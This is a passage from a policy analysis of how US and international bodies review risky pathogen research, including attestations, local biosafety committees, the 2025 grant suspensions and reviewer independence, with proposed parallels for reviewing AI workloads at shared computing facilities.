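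The university answered that the hybrid had killed fewer mice than the original strain, so the team had not made the virus more dangerous, and that the university had paid for the experiment itself. The first answer is weaker, because referral has to depend on what researchers can expect beforehand, and nobody had the mouse results then. On the question of funding, even the team's director called the rules "a murky world," according to Offord in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

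The paper acknowledged five NIH grants. The NIH official in charge of outside grants gave the university five days to explain why (Lauer, 2022). The university's research vice president replied that none of the five had funded the experiment and that three should not have been cited (Waters, 2022). According to Waters, one of the three had paid for a study of a different viral protein and, in part, for a system for building variants of the virus, which the team later used to make the hybrid. The second had gone to a clinic in Florida that developed a method for recovering live engineered viruses, and the third had helped produce the cells. The remaining two grants had bought laboratory instruments, and Waters thought it right to cite those.

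This is a reasonable reading of NIH's guidance, under which the test is whether work falls within the scope of a grant. But it means the government can pay for the equipment to make altered viruses and have no say over which viruses a laboratory makes with it.

It was also unclear whether NIH applied its own rule evenly. Zimmer and Mueller found that scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recently given mice coronaviruses engineered to carry an Omicron spike. The agency said that the P3CO rules did not apply because the researchers wanted to understand the virus, not make it more potent. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected that whether the rules apply depends on what an experiment might produce, whatever its purpose. FDA officials later told GAO that the agency had funded no research with enhanced potential pandemic pathogens,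 but the accuracy of such reports depends on how the agency classifies its own research.

Experts also disagreed about the Boston study. Syra Madad, a member of the federal biosecurity advisory board, thought it met the criteria for departmental review. The virologist Jesse Bloom did not think the risk was particularly high, because the virus was already widespread and had evolved well beyond the variants in the experiment. Both could be right, since a referral means only that someone else should review the study.

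Gillum and Vogel (2022) argue that such disputes arise because every institution interprets federal policy for itself and follows its own procedures. Outside a few areas such as select agents, a wrong interpretation carried no legal penalty. Officials also did not generally apply the P3CO rules to experiments that a scientist thought of after receiving a grant. The dispute became public through a *Daily Mail* headline about a deadly new strain. Inglesby pointed out that nobody in government has the job of scanning published papers for work that should have gone to review.

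### Signatures and audits

The US government's 2026 policy still starts with the researcher's attestation, but it makes a wrong answer riskier. The institution must also attest that it has evaluated the proposal and that the researcher's answer is correct, and an official it designates certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

The signatures expose institutions to liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Every grant or contract must state that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay, which is one of the things a plaintiff must prove. An institution that knowingly makes a false claim can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties. An employee who knows about the falsehood can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, which gives laboratory staff a strong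 reason to report it.

This threat works best against plain lies. The Act covers knowing or reckless falsehoods but not honest mistakes, and most wrong answers will look like honest mistakes because "substantial risk" is so vague. The Supreme Court also held in 2016 that the government can't make a requirement material just by calling it material. University lawyers will probably advise researchers to declare anything doubtful, which would reduce missed cases and give the review committees more to read.

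Funding agencies must still look for cases that applicants missed, as NIH staff did with their checklists, but they must now also send attestations to the ITPRB and the White House budget office. Each year the ITPRB "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of the negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their work is not restricted. The ITPRB could audit none and still comply. Even so, this is the biggest improvement on the old system, because someone outside the institution and the funding agency may now read the file even when the applicant answers "no".

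In early December 2026, ASPR had posted no reviews under the policy. It said only that a federally funded research center would administer the ITPRB, with details to follow.

The policy would have affected the three cases differently. The Wuhan grant would not have reached the attestation stage, because agencies may no longer fund life-science research in countries of concern, which include China. The mpox proposal would have needed an attestation, because the policy covers the government's own scientists and almost any disease-causing organism. A positive answer would have sent it to reviewers outside NIAID.

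The Boston experiment would still have gone without outside review. The ITPRB reviews only projects that an agency is considering for funding, and the attestations it can audit come with applications for federal money. NIH might have learned of the hybrid from the university's annual report rather than from the press, though possibly months after the team had made it.

### Declarations for computing work

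A shared computing facility should require a declaration with every application. Declarations take little effort, most applicants will answer honestly, and a signature makes it easier to hold someone responsible for a lie. But declarations fail when the applicant alone decides whether anyone else needs to look. The applicant should therefore describe the workload, and the operator's staff should decide who reviews it, using facts they can check, such as the amount of computing. Staff would also review a random sample of the applications that appear harmless.

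An audit of paperwork can't reveal what the applicant left out. NIH learned of the Wuhan hybrids about eight months after the team built them. If its terms of access let it inspect code and data, a computing operator could go further than NIH by comparing the declaration with the job itself. It could notice within hours, for example, that a job declared as climate modeling was training a language model.

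Shared tools would be a harder problem. A team might train a general model with full approval and then fine-tune it on its own machines for an undeclared purpose, much as the Boston researchers used a federally funded system for an experiment outside the grant. The original declaration should therefore cover the applicant's later plans for the model, and a change of plan should require a new declaration. The operator can enforce this only when the later work runs on the operator's machines.

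Some applicants would be governments, which are unlikely to accept anything like the False Claims Act. The practical penalty for a false declaration would be losing access to the facility, and the facility's members would have to agree on this penalty before a case involving a powerful state arose.

The Wuhan emails also suggest that the operator's own staff shouldn't treat silence as clearance, a rule that would take little effort to follow. Whoever decides that a workload doesn't need full review should sign the decision and explain it in a sentence or two, including what they checked besides the applicant's own account. An auditor could then check that explanation.

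## Local review committees and their workload

After an American biologist declares an experiment, the local biosafety committee is usually the next to read the plan. Most members are scientists with other full-time jobs. NIH set up the committees to prevent laboratory accidents, and some universities now also ask them to judge the risk of misuse.

### How a committee reviews an experiment

The NIH Guidelines require a committee to have at least five members who together know enough about genetic engineering to judge its risks. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment, according to NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009). Undark magazine's investigation *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) found that these outsiders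 are often scientists or safety professionals. Institutions with high-containment laboratories also need a biosafety officer, who inspects laboratories and often prepares applications for the committee.

A scientist registers an experiment by describing the organism, genes, methods and proposed safeguards. The committee then uses two scales, each from 1 to 4. Risk groups rank the organism. Group 1 doesn't make healthy adults ill, while group 4 causes serious disease that doctors usually can't treat. Biosafety levels rank the laboratory, from an ordinary bench at level 1 to a sealed suite at level 4. The two numbers often match but can differ, because the required biosafety level also depends on the procedure. In a draft template for committee minutes, NIH (2026) gives the example of a mouse experiment with a viral vector that needs level 2 for the injection and the next 72 hours, then level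 1.

How much review an experiment gets depends on its type. Most work that alters disease-causing organisms needs the committee's approval before it starts, and a few of the riskiest types also need NIH's. For some lower-risk work, the scientist only has to notify the committee when the experiment begins (NIH, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) of Interest to IBCs*, 2009), and the committee reviews it afterward. Other work is exempt, such as work with synthetic genetic material that cannot copy itself, insert itself into DNA or produce a potent toxin, provided nobody puts it into a human research participant (Kennesaw State University, 2021).

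Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, told Undark that each application was 50 to 100 pages long. He assigned each one to members with relevant expertise, or to someone at another university if nobody on campus knew the germ. The committee then considered whether the scientist had the experience, space and training to protect laboratory workers and the neighbors.

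NIH's template gives three sample motions: approve the project, approve it once the scientist meets certain conditions, or defer it until the scientist supplies more information. A committee can also refuse a project, but the template has no sample motion for refusal, which suggests that NIH expects most disagreements to end in changes to the plan. If the approval has conditions, someone must check that they are met. For example, the biosafety officer might inspect the safety cabinets before anyone starts work.

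### Committees that did not meet

In 2004, Edward Hammond wrote to 390 committees asking for their minutes, which NIH required them to give to any member of the public. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) reports that he asked Tulane University, which had one high-security laboratory and was building three more, for only the minutes of its last two meetings. Many universities declined to share their minutes, and some didn't seem to have an active committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, a center of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

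Hammond, a campaigner who ran a bioweapons watchdog group, was looking for evidence of weapons research. Requesting minutes is also a crude test of safety. It can expose a committee that never met, but an institution that refuses to answer may be hiding a bad committee or avoiding a hostile activist. Biosafety professionals who disliked his methods told Undark that he had found real problems.

The rules also left "some ambiguity," as NIH later acknowledged, about what counted as a clinical trial site and where its committee had to be. That could excuse a hospital that had just joined a gene therapy trial, but it is a poor excuse for a research university whose committee had no minutes.

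Later surveys are harder to dismiss because the answers came from the committees themselves. Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. According to Undark, many of those that replied were breaking NIH's rules by failing to train their members, and many were doing so by approving research without the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for making sure relevant experiments reached the committee. Compliance may well have been worse at institutions that didn't reply.

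Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute, reached a similar conclusion from several years of survey data on hundreds of institutions. In her Stanford talk *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (CISAC, 2008), she argued that the system needed immediate improvement or replacement. Race and Hammond evaluated the committees together, so her conclusion doesn't independently confirm his.

NIH sometimes stepped in. Soon after Adelman joined Virginia Tech's committee in 2007, the agency decided the committee wasn't working properly and made its members review all the relevant research on campus again. Adelman said scientists there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping." But NIH doesn't audit committees, so it generally learns of a weak one only when something else draws its attention.

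In October 2021, Undark repeated Hammond's test on a small scale by asking eight New York-area institutions for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months. Yet the three meetings that Undark's reporter watched were lively and detailed. At Columbia University, a community member questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS viruses could keep them from mixing. Secrecy is therefore weak evidence of bad review, although the committees that let a reporter in were probably among the better ones.

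None of this research compared how different committees judged the same proposal, which would be the most direct test of their quality. The surveys show that a substantial number of committees broke basic rules in the 2000s, but they can't show how often a dangerous experiment went ahead as a result.

### Staff and expertise

Universities also run research committees for experiments on people and experiments on animals. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey, compared the staff supporting these committees with the staff supporting biosafety committees. In the survey, 57 percent of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 86 percent for the animal committee and 85 percent for the committee for research on people. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because all three figures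 include the same small colleges, which may not need a full-time employee.

The committees at a single university can also differ greatly in workload. At Seoul National University, the biosafety committee handled about 200 new applications a year with 12 members and one administrator, according to *Improvement plans on the operation of the Institutional Animal Care and Use*. If those applications were as long as Virginia Tech's, they would total 10,000 to 20,000 pages a year.

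Biosafety offices, which do much of the preparation for the committees, have grown. *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals* compares surveys from 2013 to 2024. The share of American biosafety professionals who worked alone fell from 30 to 18 percent, and the share in teams of five or more rose from 21 to 37 percent. But more of them now combine biosafety with other duties. The share who spent more than three-quarters of their time on biosafety fell from 42 to 34 percent, and the share who spent a quarter or less rose from about 25 to 39 percent. The surveys count people rather than offices, so they exaggerate how common large teams are, since a team of five can supply five answers.

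The 2024 survey went to 1,096 people and drew 541 full or partial responses. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports that, among American respondents, larger safety teams were associated with more high-risk research and more effective ways for staff to report violations. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the teams were large enough. Universities that do dangerous work presumably hire more safety staff because of it.

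The committees are also short of expertise. *Biotechnology* (1987), a GAO audit, reported that genetic engineers dominated their membership and that 60 percent of the committees reviewed only genetic-engineering research. That focus suited their original task, but a committee that now reviews animal experiments, human gene therapy and bioterrorism risks needs much broader knowledge.

ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety specialists, asked NIH for clear standards for funding biosafety oversight at a level comparable to that of the other two committees. It also passed on members' comments. One objected to institutions adding safety leadership to an existing employee's workload. Another feared that administrators with no laboratory experience would approve whatever they received. The commenters chose to respond, so the share who are unhappy is probably higher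 than in the profession as a whole.

Institutions that can't staff a review committee themselves can hire a company to run one. By 2022, three companies were running more than 1,000 committees, mostly for biotechnology firms and clinical trial sites. One, Advarra, aimed to finish a review within six business days by placing the same core group of experts on hundreds of committees. Another charged about $6,000 a year and paid the members it recruited about $150 a meeting. There is an obvious conflict of interest when clients pay for their own review. Even so, experienced reviewers who see similar applications every week can probably work much faster than a university committee that meets once a month.

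### Delay, superficial review and missed cases

People who call a committee overloaded may mean that it is slow, that it reviews proposals carelessly, or that some experiments it should review never reach it. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

Delay is the easiest problem to measure and the one scientists complain about most. The best figures come from ethics boards for human research. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* covered 807 applications to 15 boards. Administrative review took longer when each staff member had more applications, and boards with more certified staff were faster. Three of the boards took a median of 57 days for committee review, compared with 28.5 days for the other 12. Biosafety committees do different work, but they probably slow down for similar reasons.

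Superficial review is hard to detect because it looks like efficiency. A committee under pressure to cut delays can do so by reading less, which improves its turnaround figures. Virginia Tech's scientists may have been happy with their committee before NIH intervened. Detecting superficial review requires examining the reasoning behind a committee's decisions or having someone else review a sample of them.

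A prompt, careful committee can still miss cases that nobody sends it. The nearly 30 institutions without a formal process in 2010 had this problem, and more reviewers wouldn't have solved it. Finding these cases requires comparing the committee's files with the institution's grants, laboratory inventories and publications. In the 2024 survey, 50 of the 407 people who answered the question didn't know whether their workplace did research covered by the DURC policy. Some of them wouldn't have needed to know, but an institution would expect these people to notice an undeclared project.

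### Why misuse is harder to judge locally

Local committees are well placed to judge containment. Members can easily inspect the room, and they may know whether the scientist is careful. The people most likely to be infected first are the laboratory's staff and neighbors, some of whom may sit on the committee. Accidents, mostly minor, also happen often enough for an institution to learn from them.

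It is hard for a committee to judge whether someone could misuse a result. The attacker may be on another continent and may need only the published paper. Deliberate attacks are so rare that a reviewer can spend a career without learning whether a judgment was right, and some of the relevant evidence is secret. At the October 2024 workshop that Gillum and colleagues organized, a participant who had served on an intelligence panel said that the threat was real but very difficult to explain outside a classified setting. Another participant said they wouldn't have considered mpox a potential pandemic pathogen before the recent outbreaks.

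Biosafety staff also spend little time on biosecurity. Of the 295 people in the 2024 survey who described how they divided their time between the two, 205 worked mostly or entirely on biosafety and 17 worked mostly or entirely on biosecurity.

Consistency between universities also matters more for preventing misuse than for laboratory safety. A university's ventilation rules mainly protect its own staff, but its refusal to create a dangerous blueprint achieves very little if another university publishes it. For both reasons, a national body with access to intelligence is better suited to make the final decision. Local reviewers are still useful for spotting cases because they know what the laboratory does.

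American policy has nevertheless kept adding misuse review to the local workload. The University of Utah (2025) wrote a 45-page procedure for reviews under the 2024 policy. The procedure took effect the day after the president ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. Workshop participants had been preparing for the same rules without knowing how much research they covered. One asked whether their committee would have to review again the 200 projects it had already approved. Another said that scientists on their campus constantly change which hosts or tissues ordinary bacteria can infect. The policy listed that effect, so read literally, it might have covered a large amount of harmless work.

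The July 2026 policy could increase the load further, because institutions with federal life-science funding must check all their life-science work and no longer have a list of agents to narrow the search. Someone has to consider what each project might lead to, and the institution has to be able to defend the conclusion. Most projects will be easy to rule out, but a university may have thousands to check, and there is no evidence yet of how long this takes.

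### Public minutes and the August 2026 draft

Institutions have had to post their meeting minutes online since June 2025. NIH's template allows them to remove trade secrets, home addresses and details that would directly compromise security. They can't remove the names of members or lead scientists, or information that is already public, such as which germs a laboratory works with.

Posted minutes allow some simple checks. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2026) records seven members present and six absent in January. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) show a half-hour slot, nine members present and no requests from the public to attend. These details don't prove that either review was poor, since a small institution may have little to discuss. But posted minutes let anyone compare hundreds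 of committees without sending 390 letters, and they should make it easy to spot a committee that never meets.

NIH's draft biosafety policy, released on August 19, 2026, would change the committees' work more deeply. The current guidelines apply according to the technique a laboratory uses, so they can exclude one that grows an unmodified dangerous bacterium but cover one that adds a harmless marker gene to it. The draft would cover biomedical laboratory research with any natural germ that causes human disease, as well as toxins, prions, and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. Many committees would see less change than this suggests, because most of those in the national benchmarking survey were already reviewing hazards that NIH didn't require them to review. Members of the University of Chicago's committee told NIH that adding natural germs was appropriate given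 the risks.

To free up committee time, the draft would reduce review of low-risk work. According to a comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026), one member or a small group could approve certain projects on the committee's behalf, including projects involving natural germs in risk group 2, modified organisms in group 1 and well-understood cell lines. The current guidelines don't allow this, although many committees surveyed in the 2000s said they did it anyway. The draft would allow it and require the minutes to list every project approved this way.

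Committees would also gain more say over containment. At present they need NIH's permission to lower the biosafety level of any project. Under the draft, they could do so without NIH's permission for agents in risk group 2, and NIH would have to approve only the first such request for an agent in group 3 or 4. NIH would approve a written assurance from each institution every four years instead of receiving a yearly list of members. The draft keeps the two unaffiliated members and limits each project's approval to three years, according to *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary by the compliance training company CITI Program.

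Comments on the draft closed on October 19, and NIH had not published a final version by early December 2026. The final version would take effect six months after publication, so committees will work under the old guidelines until at least June 2027. NIH concedes that institutions will need resources to carry out the policy, but has so far promised only guidance documents. The draft would let committees spend less time on harmless projects, but the July 2026 policy requires somebody at the institution to check all of them for misuse.

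### Tiers and standing approvals for computing work

A shared computing facility would have the same mixture of many routine jobs and a few alarming ones. ABSA's proposal to NIH is a good starting point because it comes from people who do this work every day. It sorts projects into three tiers:

| Tier | Who reviews | Examples in biology | A possible equivalent in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Registration only, or the biosafety officer | Routine gene copying; well-studied human cells | A weather simulation; rerunning an approved job |
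| Moderate risk | One or more designated members | Well-understood changes to group 2 germs | Fine-tuning a familiar model for a narrow task |
| Higher risk | The full committee | Group 3 and 4 germs; new or complex procedures | A large training run; a new training method |

ABSA puts unfamiliar work in the top tier even when the germ is only in risk group 2. A computing facility should copy this rule, since a small job that uses a new method may be harder to judge than a large one that resembles many earlier runs. The middle tier also needs a safeguard against careless or overly friendly reviewers. American animal research committees provide one by letting any member demand a review by the full committee.

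Standing approval would save even more time. In biology, one registration covers a line of work for several years, and ABSA would let biologists add new strains without a full review if the risk stayed the same. A computing operator could approve a research group's program for a year, within limits on the code, the type of data and the amount of computing. Software could compare each job with those limits and send anything outside them to a person. The limits should apply to a group's combined jobs as well as to each one, because many small fine-tuning jobs can add up to a model that nobody would have approved.

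The facility should pay its reviewers. Volunteers may suit an occasional hard case that needs rare expertise, but biology's experience suggests they are poorly suited to a steady flow of applications. Paid staff could also keep a searchable record of past decisions. One ABSA member wanted NIH to provide a similar record so that institutions wouldn't have to keep asking for approvals that NIH had already given to others.

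The division between local and central review also carries over to AI. Staff at each data center are well placed to check whether a workload is cut off from the internet, who can copy the finished model and whether the emergency shutdown works. They are no better placed than a university committee to judge what a hostile government could do with the model, so a central panel should decide that. The panel would have to review the work first, because how strictly a site must isolate a model depends on what the model may be able to do. In biology, the risk group gives the local committee a starting point for choosing a biosafety level. AI developers have not agreed on an equivalent scale, and without one, each data center would invent its own.

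## Independence from applicants, funders and governments

A central panel is useful only if its members can approve or refuse proposals against the wishes of powerful people. Reviewers in biology have faced pressure from the scientists and companies they review, the agencies that fund the research, and the politicians who oversee those agencies.

A reviewer has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from a particular decision, but this doesn't prove that anyone influenced the decision. Conflicts are easy to document because anyone can find out who employs a reviewer, while influence is much harder to prove because reviewers mostly deliberate in private and rarely admit to giving way. In biology, there are many documented conflicts of interest but only a few cases in which someone clearly changed the outcome.

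### Colleagues and clients

Most members of a local committee work for the institution that will receive the grant. Federal grants usually include money for the institution's overheads, so their employer gains from an approval. Members also have to keep working with each other, and a scientist who objects to a colleague's experiment may have their own application before the same committee next month.

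Biosafety committees need two outside members partly to offset the other members' loyalty to their employer. The United States Government's 2026 policy doesn't require outside members for IREs and only encourages institutions to include local residents. It does require institutions to ensure that members have no conflicts of interest "with research under their review." This rule presumably stops scientists from judging their own projects. It can't sensibly cover the employer's interest in the grant, because that would disqualify almost everyone on the committee.

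Universities also have a reason to be strict. Under the same policy, the government may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's own, and the institution could then lose its federal life-science money. That would cost a large university far more than refusing a single grant. But the threat mainly deters violations that an outsider is likely to discover.

Publishing members' names helps a little to protect a committee's independence. Under the draft biosafety policy that NIH released in August 2026, every institution would have to keep a current list of its biosafety committee's members on its website. A neighbor or journalist could then check whether a member works with the applicant. The July 2026 policy doesn't require the same for IREs, although they make the more sensitive judgments.

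Commercial committees have a more direct conflict of interest, because the company under review pays the reviewer and can hire a different one next year. The best test of whether this matters comes from the review of experiments on people. In 2009, GAO investigators invented a medical company and a dangerous surgical gel, then asked three review boards to approve a trial. Two refused, but the third, a for-profit firm called Coast IRB, approved it. The test couldn't show whether Coast wanted the business or just read the application carelessly. Either way, an applicant who can choose among boards needs to find only one that is lenient.

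The evidence of influence is better in the case of EcoHealth Alliance. The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021) reported that NIH let the group draft oversight language for its own grant during the informal vetting of 2016. The drafting alone does not prove the evasion alleged in the title, since NIH staff might have chosen similar terms themselves. But even if everyone acted in good faith, the applicant influenced its own oversight by helping to write a rule that it would later have to obey.

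### Agencies that review what they fund

Officials at an agency that funds research want the research to succeed. They chose the projects, often after years of planning, and a public finding that a project is too dangerous reflects badly on them. About 95 percent of NIH's budget supports research, according to GAO, and NIAID has a special duty to respond to new infectious diseases. NIAID officials could sincerely believe that a risky flu experiment would save lives, which would also bias them.

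GAO judges oversight bodies partly by whether they are "structurally distinct and separate" from whatever they oversee, a test it developed for nuclear safety. Similarly, the White House's 2017 guidance suggested that departments place the review of pandemic pathogens in offices that do not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the work. The health department's P3CO panel roughly met this standard because ASPR, the preparedness office, coordinated it. However, a NIAID committee decided which outside projects the panel would see.

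A committee of NIH officials made the decision for experiments in NIH's own laboratories. NIH did not require that committee to check in-house proposals for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens until September 2022, nearly five years after the P3CO framework began.

GAO criticized the framework's vague standard for referral and its lack of transparency, but did not list a lack of independence among its shortcomings. Agency officials had told the auditors that independent internal committees handled referrals. However, a committee can be independent of the official who manages a grant and still belong to the institute that wants the results.

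There is no proof that this conflict kept dangerous projects from the panel, since NIAID's few referrals have other possible explanations. GAO examined the two bird flu awards that went ahead after review and found that NIAID's conditions matched the panel's recommendations.

The health department did not publish the names or qualifications of the panel's reviewers, so outsiders could not check whether any of them had a stake in a project. The panel's chair selected the members and the head of ASPR confirmed them, but the procedures did not make clear who appointed the chair or for how long. The chair told GAO that the members were all department officials, so they worked for the same secretary as the director of NIH.

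The department had a serious reason for keeping the names confidential. Its officials told GAO that staff had faced threats to their safety because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. NIH also argued that private discussion allows reviewers to criticize a proposal frankly, but that requires keeping only the deliberations private. The department could have published the members' qualifications without identifying them. Because of the secrecy, GAO could not determine whether the panel had the expertise it needed.

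The 2024 policy would not have removed the funders' conflict of interest. According to the magazine Reason (2025), it still left agencies such as NIH to decide which experiments needed the tougher review, and creating public oversight outside the department that funds the research would take an act of Congress.

### The 2025 suspensions

The clearest case of political pressure began with the May 2025 executive order. In June, NIH announced that it would terminate support for dangerous gain-of-function work in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest. Grant holders had to check their own projects against the new definition and report any that met it. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* reports that they had 13 days.

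NIH's leadership also asked NIAID to identify projects that could meet the definition. NIAID's staff drew up a list, cut it to the projects they judged dangerous, and submitted the shorter version. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list, and NIH suspended the projects on it.

Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards. At least 22 were for tuberculosis research by its count, more than earlier news reports had found. NIH had flagged 12 of those because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment or harder to detect. The group says that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium survives antibiotics or escapes the immune system, and that some were meant to weaken it. In a letter to the White House, Memoli listed another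 172 awards that NIH might suspend.

OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement on X in which NIH defended the pause order. NIH argued that the executive order covered projects that might be dangerous, so the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" that was not theirs to make. The pause was temporary, and officials would make the final decisions under the policy the White House was still writing.

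Scientists objected to both the breadth of the list and how NIH had compiled it. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe. In a letter on behalf of 40 organizations, ASM (2025) called the suspensions abrupt and arbitrary. It said the suspensions had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had conducted safely for more than 40 years and that had already passed peer and biosafety review. Many of the signatories represent people who depend on such grants, and Treatment Action Group also signed, so the letter does not independently confirm the group's account.

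NIH's argument is stronger than its critics acknowledge. The staff who shortened the list worked for the institute that funded the projects, the conflict of interest that advocates of independent review have long criticized. If leadership asks for every possible case and the funder's staff remove some, a cautious director has good reason to ask for those cases back.

The scientists have the better argument about what came next. The NIAID staff were apparently the only people in the process who had assessed the projects individually. Memoli's order set their assessment aside, and no other reviewer was ready to reassess the projects. The pause had no end date and continues until the new review system is in place. A researcher with a harmless project could therefore lose more than a year without anyone concluding that the project was dangerous.

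Both sides agree that a senior official overrode the experts' narrower list, so the influence is documented. Whether it was also capture depends on his motive. Memoli may have been enforcing the order as written, or he may have wanted to please a White House that had promised to end this research. The public evidence fits either explanation.

Political control over NIH's grants has since grown. *Changes at NIH give political appointees greater power* (Allen, 2025) reported in September 2025 that the administration had given notice that political appointees would ultimately decide who receives the agency's money. Any outside panel that advises NIH will therefore be advising political appointees.

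### The new review body and its rival in Congress

The ITPRB is the US government's response to the complaint that funders reviewed themselves. It serves every agency, and government policy calls for members with expertise ranging from molecular biology and ethics to cybersecurity and law enforcement. Intelligence agencies will be able to share what they know about possible misuse. The ITPRB must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. The P3CO panel had none of these disclosure rules.

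The review body's independence is less secure than the term "third-party" suggests. The funding agencies are responsible for establishing the body, and government officials may be members. The policy doesn't specify who appoints the members, can dismiss them or pays them. It leaves the charter and the review criteria to the body, and doesn't make clear whether the members' names will be public or shared only with other officials. The White House has the final say over each agency's plan for carrying out the policy.

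Applicants also keep much of their influence. The researcher and the IRE jointly write the full risk-benefit assessment on which the ITPRB bases its recommendation. If the ITPRB wants more information, it asks the same people. Even if its members are completely independent, they may see the project mainly as the applicant describes it. They could commission their own assessment of the most worrying proposals, but the policy doesn't require this.

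The fast track has a similar weakness. The head of an agency, after consulting two White House officials, can request a review within 30 days for a declared emergency or a project critical to national security, but only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks. Whether they do is one of the main questions the reviewers are supposed to consider, and with only a month to work, they may be reluctant to contradict an agency head who has already answered it.

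The funder still makes the final decision, as it did under P3CO. Officials told GAO that when the government was writing the 2017 guidance, the National Security Council determined that only the funding agency had the authority to award money or attach conditions. Under the 2026 policy, if the ITPRB recommends stricter safeguards for a project that isn't barred, the agency can decline to impose them.

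The October deadline for setting up the ITPRB has passed. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the policy as a whole was expected to take effect in mid-November. By early December, ASPR had not announced that the body was operating. A federally funded research center is due to run it. These centers are privately run organizations that work for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. This would give the reviewers some independence from NIH's chain of command, although the center would still need the government to renew its contract.

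Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly proposed a more independent design, most recently in the Risky Research Review Act. According to GAO, bills introduced in the Senate and the House in March 2025 would create an independent board to review federal funding for high-risk life-science research. Agencies could not fund such research without the board's approval. The president would appoint the members, most of them scientists from outside government.

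| | P3CO panel | ITPRB | Board in the Risky Research Review Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | The health department | The funding agencies together | Congress |
| Who picks the members | The chair, with confirmation by the head of ASPR | Not specified | The president |
| Are the names public? | No | Unclear | Yes, in practice |
| Can the funder ignore its advice? | Yes | Yes, unless the project is DGOF research | No |

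The proposed board would solve the problem of funders reviewing themselves. It would do less about political pressure, because a president who wanted a certain kind of research to continue or stop could choose members who agreed. The board's binding power makes this risk more serious, since a captured board with a veto can do more damage than a captured advisory panel. Congress had not passed the bill when the White House created the ITPRB.

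### Smallpox and the limits of international review

International review of dangerous research already exists for one virus, variola, which causes smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and the known stocks of live virus have since ended up in two laboratories, at CDC in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state institute in Siberia. In 1999, WHO's member states postponed destroying these stocks to allow more research. They also asked for a group of experts to advise on which research was necessary, and this group became the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research.

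WHO appoints the members, who come from different parts of the world and include virologists and public health experts. Scientists from the two laboratories attend the meetings to report on their work. When a laboratory proposes an experiment, a scientific subcommittee considers whether it is essential for public health and whether it requires live virus. Most of the approved work has concerned vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. WHO's member states have ruled out genetic engineering of the virus. WHO sends teams to inspect both laboratories.

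In 2007, WHO's member states asked its director-general to review the membership of the committee that oversees research with live smallpox virus. They wanted better geographical balance, more experts from developing countries, and members free of conflicts of interest. Very few people have worked with the live virus, and most of them had worked for or collaborated with one of the laboratories under review.

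A useful test of this committee's independence is whether it could stop an experiment that one of the host governments was determined to carry out. The number of refusals would be a poor measure. Only two laboratories can apply, and their scientists hear the committee's views at its meetings, so they can easily avoid proposing anything it would reject.

WHO has no legal power to take the smallpox virus away or shut a laboratory, and its member states have never enforced a date for destroying the stocks. They set a deadline of June 1999, but the United States announced that spring that it would keep its stock. The members then voted for a delay and have postponed the decision repeatedly since. The arrangement depends on the consent of the United States and Russia, which each have reasons to keep the virus and to know what the other is doing with it.

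The committee also reviews only the work it knows about. The United States was one of two countries that WHO had trusted to keep smallpox virus, but the US government did not know where all of its virus was. In July 2014, according to GAO, FDA researchers found vials of live virus in a cold room at one of the agency's laboratories.

For other pathogens, review is a national matter, and countries differ widely. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) compared US precautions with the public documents of ten members of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the European Union and the African Union. GAO sorted the US precautions for high-risk agents and research into nine areas. Canada's documents matched seven, Australia's and China's matched six, and those of the other seven members matched fewer. China's documents did not call for security checks on people who handle high-risk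 agents.

These figures compare documents, and GAO did not examine whether any country enforces its rules. Some governments may also keep their rules for dangerous agents secret. Japan had no national guidance covering all biological agents, yet two of its universities had published their own safety manuals. GAO took some of the precautions from the 2012 and 2014 DURC policies, which the United States replaced five months after the report came out.

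An international body can't assume that approval in one country means the same as approval in another. Under American policy, US agencies judge whether foreign institutions meet US standards. A single funder can do that with its own money, but a facility that many countries own could hardly let one of them judge the others. It would have to apply its own standard to every applicant, including those whose governments had already approved the work.

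### Choosing and paying reviewers for AI workloads

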